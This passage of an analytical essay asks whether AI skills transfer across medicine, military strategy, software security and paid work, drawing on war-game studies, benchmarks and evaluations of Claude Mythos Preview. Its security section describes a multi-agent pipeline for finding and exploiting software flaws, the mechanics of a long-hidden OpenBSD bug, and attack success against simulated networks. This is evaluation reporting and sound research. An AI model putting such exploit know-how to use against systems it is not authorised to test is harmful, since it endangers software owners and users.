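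As with a doctor's decision to treat, the same prediction can justify opposite choices. A commander whose river crossing has a 70 percent chance of success should attack if failure would be twice as bad as success would be good, but wait if it would be three times as bad. The commander has to judge how bad it would be to lose a battalion, and a better prediction would not settle that.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue on economic grounds that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier, just as people buy more butter when bread becomes cheaper, because each new prediction is useful only to someone who knows what they want. In the second DASH experiment, for example, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Even if 97 percent were workable, someone would have to find the nine that weren't and choose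 among the other 291.

Goldfarb and Lindsay think that how much machines can do in war depends on the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgements. If people can specify their judgement in advance and there is plenty of data, as in logistics, software can do the whole job. When the goals are clear but the data are poor, automation is dangerous because a weapon may fire at the wrong target. Intelligence and planning often have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people and machines to share the work. They think people keep the advantage in strategy and command, where the data are poor and the judgements difficult.

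If an army's AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem by inventing new tactics, feeding the AI false data or presenting targets that would be controversial to attack. Gemini's failed forecast shows that an opponent can defeat a predictor just by changing its own behaviour.

One reply is that models now weigh aims. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 wrote that it wanted to recover territory without using nuclear weapons, and it often gave up ground to avoid using them. A model could also read a government's laws, speeches and orders and predict which outcome the government would prefer. Judgement would then be partly a prediction problem, although the mission analysis results suggest that models still miss many of the judgements that orders imply.

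However, the aims that models express are not very stable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models and asked every question five times. In crises that could escalate, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the questions. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea, which may be a reasonable response to its situation or a stereotype. Newer models might be more consistent, but their preferences could still be wrong for the country they advise. The two versions of GPT-4 in Rivera and colleagues' study behaved so differently partly because of training decisions OpenAI made for its own reasons.

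Goldfarb and Lindsay's objection is strongest for judgments about ultimate aims, such as how many lives a province is worth, and weaker for the choice of intermediate aims, such as taking the far bank of a river, because that choice depends mostly on prediction.

### Why nobody can mark a strategy

Advice on military strategy is harder to test than a medical diagnosis, which researchers can compare with later test results for many patients. Wars are rare. If a model's advice raised a country's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, a very large benefit, researchers would need about 200 wars to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. The outcome of each war would also depend on allies, money, weather and luck, and nobody could rerun it with a different plan.

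War games can be rerun, but someone has to decide what each move achieves. Prussian officers used tables and dice for this in the 1820s, but by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for much of this role, having it describe the consequences of every action, while Payne used fixed rules that favoured escalation. A model can therefore win because its strategy suits the umpire or the rules.

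*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measures how much umpires affect a game's outcomes. Epstein took 378 actions from a game about an AI security incident, kept the dice rolls fixed and had AI umpires rule on each action twice. Umpires who could adjust a number from the rulebook changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes the second time, while those who set the difficulty freely changed 14 to 16 percent. A panel of four umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successes moved by only 8. Comparing only the totals would have hidden most of the reversals. The game wasn't military, and Epstein tested the umpires only for consistency, which is a lower standard than correctness.

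Human experts don't provide a firm standard either. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four qualified planners mark the same mission analyses. The planners' agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though they only had to judge whether each analysis met specific requirements. The studies by Lamparth and colleagues and by Jensen and colleagues avoided this problem by using scenarios with no correct answer. They can therefore show that a model is more aggressive than experts or another model, but not which is the better strategist.

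Some parts of strategy are easier to score. Researchers can check a forecast of the opponent's next move as soon as the opponent moves, and engineers can check whether a bridge will carry a tank. Researchers could test models on many such forecasts, against opponents whose habits change without warning. Good results would be useful evidence about one part of strategy, but they couldn't show whether an objective, such as crossing a river, was worth pursuing.

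## Finding software vulnerabilities

A flaw in a program is much easier to judge than a military plan, because an analyst can run the program as often as she likes and see what happens. Security is therefore probably the easiest of the three professions in which to measure and train AI.

Much of the public evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, who used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing.

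### The analyst's task

An analyst looks for code that resembles a known kind of mistake, works out whether an outsider could trigger it, and decides where to look next. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that shows how hard it can be to tell whether anyone could trigger a mistake. Mythos found the flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, where it had gone unnoticed for 27 years. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

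When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived so the sender can resend the rest. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. An analyst might well notice the missing check and dismiss it, because it is harmless on its own.

A second mistake could crash the machine, but only if a number was both below one point and above another, higher point. This was possible because the numbers wrap around, as the hours do on a clock. Nine o'clock is six hours after three and also six hours before it, so "earlier" and "later" are only reliable for times that are close together. Because of the missing check, an attacker could send a number so far away that both comparisons came out true. Neither mistake mattered without the other, so finding the flaw took more than matching code to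 known errors.

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used much the same procedure on every program:

1. Mythos rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5.
2. Separate copies of Mythos start on the highest-rated files, with a short prompt that just asks for a security vulnerability.
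3. Each copy reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to test the guess.
4. Another copy checks whether the reported flaws are real and important.

Rating the files takes a little strategy, but the researchers designed the overall approach, and choosing files well matters less when they can run many copies. The researchers ran the procedure on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 and got several dozen other findings. A person who can read only a few files a week has to choose much more carefully. Ning Zhang, a computer scientist interviewed by WashU, thinks such models are a threat because of their speed and scale, not because they can out-think people.

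With an earlier model, a person had to supply more of the strategy. OpenAI describes how the engineer Andrew MacPherson used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to study a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Simple requests failed, so he prompted the model many times, refining his prompts as he went. The work led to the discovery of three more flaws.

### What Anthropic trained Mythos to do

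Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have" its security skills, and that these skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If so, Anthropic got a valuable professional skill without aiming for it, much as the shared-ability explanation would predict.

The claim is narrow, because a model could practise some security tasks even if nobody was trying to teach it to break into computers. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further and reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic had also worked on security skills before. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) calls the skills of earlier Claude models "byproducts" of building useful assistants, but it also describes a small research team that worked on making Claude Sonnet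 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws. The team avoided skills that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Mythos's training reused any of this work, its skill at finding flaws would come partly from security training, but its skill at exploiting them could still be a by-product.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Exploiting a flaw means using it to do something that benefits an attacker, such as taking control of the machine. This often takes more than one flaw. For example, a flaw that lets an attacker change the computer's memory is of little use if the system stores data and code at random locations, so the attacker first needs another flaw that reveals where they are. Writing an exploit is therefore a planning problem in which each step has to make the next one possible.

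Mythos was far better at this than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits. In another test, they gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, sometimes by chaining flaws together. Mythos also found many new Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Linux's layers of defence stopped it from exploiting any of them remotely.

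The difference between 2 and 181 could come from a moderate general improvement in Mythos's reasoning, because small errors compound over a long task. If an exploit takes 20 steps that must all be right, raising the accuracy of each step from 80 to 97 percent raises the success rate from about 1 to 54 percent. A moderate improvement could therefore look like a sudden new skill.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports tests by people outside Anthropic. In one set of challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

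The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do it. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed on a second network, which simulates industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which captured the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

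These networks test planning more than strategy, because nobody was defending them and Mythos wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, where people would notice the attack and respond.

### How much of the improvement was new

The most careful outside review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding vulnerabilities separately from exploiting them. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a version of its capabilities index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

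The practical gain in finding flaws is less clear. Models already score near the maximum on every benchmark of that skill, so Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) looked at the flaws that 21 large organisations had made public. It reports that they disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, after Anthropic announced Mythos, which was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the model's release. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

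Older models could find flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, serious flaws in open-source software, with standard tools but no specialised instructions. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, had checked its code with several AI tools before it tried Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Mythos could also have found so little because curl had few flaws left.

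Firefox is a better case for Mythos. Techzine reports that Mozilla, the browser's maker, used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Some of the increase may be due to more searching. Epoch thinks Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter, both of which save people time. When security contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos's reports, they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as Mythos 89 percent of the time.

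Recognising suspicious code is mostly pattern recognition, while building an exploit depends much more on planning. Models seem to have become good at recognising suspicious code well before they became good at building exploits, even though both tasks belong to the same profession. Similarly, in medicine, models that recognised diseases very well were much worse at weighing uncertain evidence. This pattern is some evidence against a single underlying ability, although building exploits may just be a harder use of the same ability.

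### A short step from writing code

Even if Carlini and colleagues are entirely right about where Mythos's skills came from, their claim is at most an example of near transfer, where a skill carries over to a similar task. Ordinary programming already involves reading code, guessing why it goes wrong and running it to check, so a better programmer should also be better at finding security flaws. That is little evidence about whether the same training would help a model diagnose chest pain or solve river-crossing puzzles.

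The coverage explanation also fits security. Pretraining data contain huge amounts of code and many descriptions of past flaws. Carlini and colleagues point out that a flaw nobody knew about can't have been in the training data, so Mythos must have discovered it. Mythos can't have remembered that particular flaw, but it could have learned from thousands of similar ones. Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite human researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw.

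Success is also easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the first the company has trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Security challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% |
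| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Work on a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 64.0% | 77.3% |

Security scores rose by 10 points while software engineering scores barely changed. This suggests an effect of security training, but the gain could also be a by-product of better command-line skills, since command-line work improved even more and security challenges involve a lot of it.

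While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce its hacking ability without reducing its other abilities. The model was notably better than Opus 4.6 at difficult programming. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw after reading a description of it. The security blogger jcmunera reports scores of 73.1 percent for Opus 4.7 and 83.1 percent for Mythos, and Epoch AI reports 74 percent for Opus 4.6. So programming improved while this security skill stayed about the same, and apparently one can improve without the other to some extent. However, Epoch suspects that the leading models are close to the highest achievable score on CyberGym, which would make small differences hard to interpret.

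A later model, Claude Opus 5, is a better test of the by-product claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company did not specifically train Opus 5 for security tasks, and that any skill it has at them probably comes from general improvement. Opus 5 is better than its predecessor at finding flaws, which supports the claim. But it is far worse at exploiting them than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, although the two models are comparable on many other evaluations. If skill at exploiting flaws came automatically with good coding and reasoning, the gap should be smaller.

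One possible explanation is that Mythos 5 is better at making progress on long tasks, which would be a general ability that many benchmarks are too short to measure. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that on two tests of exploit writing, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six. Comparing the two models on long tasks unrelated to computers would help show whether the advantage is general.

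### Rules that are not in the code

Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, argues that many flaws that don't cause crashes are impossible to recognise without knowing what the software is for and who is allowed to do what. Recognising a memory error doesn't require this knowledge, because copying more data into a block of memory than it can hold is a mistake in any program. Saxe expects cheap superintelligence to find and fix such errors with little human help.

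His example of a harder flaw is in a database of medical records. The organisation allows only doctors who are US citizens to see the records, but the program also gives access to nurse practitioners who are citizens. The program runs as written and the code doesn't state the rule, so an analyst could read every line without seeing anything wrong.

Saxe thinks mathematical proof won't solve this problem, because a proof covers only the properties someone has specified and may rest on false assumptions. For example, a program may be provably safe as long as its input meets a certain condition. If criminals take over the trusted website that supplies the input, the input may not meet that condition, and then the proof no longer guarantees that the program is safe.

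Mythos can already find some flaws of this kind. Carlini and colleagues report that it understood that a login page should admit only authorised users and found several ways around such pages. But the purpose of a login page is common knowledge, and a model will have read about thousands of them, whereas the hospital's rule is specific to that hospital. These flaws are also harder to confirm, because no crash shows that the model is right. Partly for that reason, Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory errors, which make up about 70 percent of the flaws on Anthropic (2026)'s list that have standard public records.

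People can supply some of the missing context. OpenAI's security tool, Codex Security, works from a "threat model" of each program, which describes what needs protection and from whom. If no threat model exists, the tool writes one. If the hospital gave such a tool its access rules, the tool would probably notice the nurse practitioners. Supplying context is the argument's fourth step, and it seems likely to work when somebody has written the rules down.

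It is less likely to work when the staff know the rule but haven't written it down, as with much of what the lung specialist knew before engineers built PUFF. Sometimes nobody has decided whether nurse practitioners should see the records. A better model could point out the question, but someone with authority over the hospital's policy would have to answer it before anyone could say whether the program had a flaw.

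### Found and fixed

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software:

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94 percent of what they reviewed, so most of the findings are probably real. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without that review, and some of those may be false alarms. Developers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them.

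Earlier in the year, the security company VulnCheck made a more critical count. Of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed at the time, only 202, or 0.8 percent, had been fixed. The low fix rate shows that not every finding improves security, but it is a poor measure of the models' skill, because most of the findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace.

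OpenAI reports much larger numbers for Codex Security, which has scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers have marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic process has marked more than 500,000 others. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI's total comes mostly from the automatic process, and a company that scans its own code can fix it without waiting for an outside maintainer.

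Repairing a flaw can also be harder than finding it, because the repair must not change what the program is supposed to do. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5 to patch known flaws. Claude then compared the results with patches people had written and judged only 15 percent to be equivalent. Some of the others may have been correct in a different way, and newer models are probably much better at patching. But a model still has to infer the program's purpose from the code when nobody has explained it.

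## Paid work across many occupations

The argument draws a conclusion about intellectual work in general from a small sample of three professions, namely doctors, officers and analysts. Two studies published in October 2025 tested AI systems on many kinds of paid work. The best system's work was at least as good as an expert's nearly half the time in one study, but on only one project in forty in the other.

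### Tasks from 44 occupations

The better result comes from *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) that covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. People in these occupations work mostly on computers and together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually some files to work from, and the expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or engineering drawing. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

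For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's, without labels. In 47.6 percent of comparisons, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the human's or better. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok 4's work occasionally included its name. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71 percent of the time.

This score is now old, and current models should do much better, since the win rate among OpenAI's models rose from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o to 39.0 percent for GPT-5 in little more than a year. Scores also varied widely by sector. The strongest models nearly matched experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors.

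GPT-5 often lost because of careless formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a page of general instructions, which included converting its documents into images and looking at them before handing them in. It then inspected its work this way in 97 percent of cases, up from 15 percent, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The instructions weren't specific to any occupation, so checking finished work seems to be a modest component that many jobs share.

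A person may still have to review the result, which takes up much of the time saved. Suppose a worker lets GPT-5 try each task, reviews its product, and does the task again by hand if the product isn't good enough. An expert needs 404 minutes for the average task and 109 minutes for a review, and GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is

4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it this way saves only 11 percent of the expert's time. With GPT-4o, the same procedure takes longer than doing the work unaided. The calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. Experts judged that about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing answers would have been catastrophic in real use, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

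### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 complete projects, mostly bought from freelancers. The projects cover fields including architecture, product design, data analysis and video games. An AI system receives the brief and input files and must deliver everything the client asked for. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the freelancer's.

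Manus, a commercial AI agent, did best, completing 2.5 percent of projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2.1 percent, and GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent. The judges found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI systems' deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes, and a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The systems' few successes included logos, sound effects, written reports and interactive charts.

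| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Tasks that experts prepared from their work | Complete projects, mostly from freelancers |
| Range | 44 occupations | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best result in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

GDPval's tasks were easier partly because someone had already worked out what the model needed to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. But missing information can't explain much of the 2.5 percent result, because Mazeika and colleagues also made sure that their briefs and files were sufficient.

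The length of the projects probably matters more. Suppose a project has four parts, each as hard as a GDPval task, and the client will reject it if any part falls short. A system that succeeds on 47.6 percent of the parts will complete about 5 percent of the projects (0.476⁴). The comparison is rough, because the parts of a project don't fail independently and a product can be worse than an expert's but still usable.

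The projects also involve more film, animation and 3D design, where the system has to look at its work to judge its quality. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to systems that couldn't check their work and fix mistakes. Newer models may have improved a lot at this. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 additional tasks from 36 more occupations, but reports results only for the original 220 tasks. The additional tasks have a median of six reference files each, compared with one in GDPval.

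### Similar growth, unequal levels

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares fields by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to do it. METR assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. For software tasks, the factor was about 1.8, so a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete 50 percent of 100-minute tasks, 35 percent of 200-minute tasks and 14 percent of 800-minute tasks.

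METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screens and web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR assessed by a different method, doubled only about every 20 months.

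The shared-ability explanation can account for this pattern if one ability is improving everywhere while each field has its own handicap. In one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 percent of the failures its designers examined. A model that gets better at planning can take on longer tasks while still missing buttons, so its horizon grows at the usual rate from a lower level. Tesla's software is a separate system, so it would not automatically benefit from what language models learn.

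The coverage explanation predicts much the same pattern. Developers may be working on all of these skills at once, and may have started later on computer use or had less material for it. METR's comparison doesn't favor either explanation, because it covers fields that already have benchmarks, and benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run, easy to score and therefore easy to train on. METR points out that the skills of managers and nurses, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing.

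The unequal levels count against the idea that three components account for most of the skill in every task. A model can work out how to do an office job and still fail at it because it can't click accurately, even though accurate clicking is not a main component of intellectual work.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) joins Burnham in treating developers' spending on specialised training as evidence that skills transfer poorly. He quotes Beren Millidge, who compares paying experts for worked examples to bringing back expert systems such as MYCIN on a large scale. Dwarkesh argues that a model that learned like a person would not need to practise using each piece of software in advance. One reply is that training a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it on the job. Dwarkesh accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks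 it doesn't explain all of the spending.

METR's own tasks raise a similar problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the longer tasks in an earlier version of the test were security challenges and machine-learning work, which developers were already training models to do. It also notes that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

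METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The tasks are still mostly software tasks, so the result doesn't show that models can do 27 hours of a nurse's or a manager's work.

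### Whether feedback is a better explanation

An October 2026 column by Gautam Mukunda in The Korea Times offers another way to predict where AI will do well. Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, thinks intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear. The Wright brothers tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and beat a better-funded rival whose models didn't work at full size. But a cancer treatment can take years to show results, and good writing has no clear test. On this view, AI could improve much faster at a programmer's work than at a doctor's, even if both consist mostly of pattern recognition and planning.

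Reinforcement learning depends on an automatic check, so models should do worse at work that can't be checked automatically. Results on some of METR's new tasks fit this prediction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

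Results from paid work fit the feedback explanation less well. Models came close to parity with experts on GDPval's government tasks, although government work isn't known for quick, clear feedback. Several of the successes in the Remote Labor Index were logos and written reports, which no program can mark as right or wrong. Models have plenty of examples of both to learn from, so coverage explains these results better than feedback does.

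OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures for the work that the company's own researchers hand to AI agents, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds results for broader categories from August to October 2026:

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
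| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

If feedback were the main influence, writing code should be near the top and communication near the bottom. The comparison is unreliable, because the coding tasks may have been longer or harder and because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the agents' improvement since March.

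Mukunda could fairly reply that GDPval's experts judged the work without seeing its consequences. A plan for a chain of shops can impress an expert who reads it for an hour and still lose money a year later. Models may have learned to write what experts like to read, which is easier than giving advice that works.

Feedback may predict where models improve fastest better than it predicts where they are already good. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but its evidence came mostly from programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score tasks too.

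AI also shows signs of improving at choosing what to research, the part of an AI researcher's job most like strategy. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

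Feedback and shared components could both matter. Quick feedback in programming might train a model to check its work, and the model might then do the same in law or accounting. The experiments on training in one field found some transfer of this kind, but models still needed feedback in the new field.

### What jobs need besides the three components

Experienced employees know a lot that nobody has written down, such as which customer always pays late or why the last reorganisation failed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee or outside contractor can do in eight hours than to what someone who knows the job can do in that time. GDPval excludes tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge.

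Figures from real work suggest that this matters. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That is fast progress, but the tasks are far shorter than the 27 hours in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the length of task agents complete 80 percent of the time is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that projections from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times too high, respectively.

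Much of this gap may come from how researchers measure human time. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. At ten times faster, OpenAI's gap would shrink from 33 times to about three. The remainder could reflect vague instructions, faulty tools or a lack of context, though Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure for some of these problems.

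Most jobs also involve other people. GDPval excludes communication between individuals, and the Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with a client or a team. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between real work and its original tasks. Those tasks involved no cooperation or competition with others, and few of them penalized mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. A staff officer planning a river crossing faces all three conditions, since the artillery has its own commander, a battalion sent to the wrong bank may be lost, and there are few boats.

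Employees also learn on the job. Dwarkesh considers this ability the most important thing missing from AI models, and GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories supports his view, at least for models of that time. A model that can't learn from last week's mistakes needs someone to write them down for it or retrain it. This may be tolerable in a job that changes slowly, because a developer can correct a mistake once for every copy of the model. It is a bigger handicap in a new kind of job, where nobody yet knows what the common mistakes are.

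Mazeika and colleagues are more optimistic that AI could do new jobs. Calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people moved to. They argue that an AI system that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of people's general mental skills, and could automate new jobs as they appeared. The condition about overfitting is essential, because a system that had learned every existing job from examples of that job could score 100 percent on the index and still be no more use than a calculator in a job created after its training.
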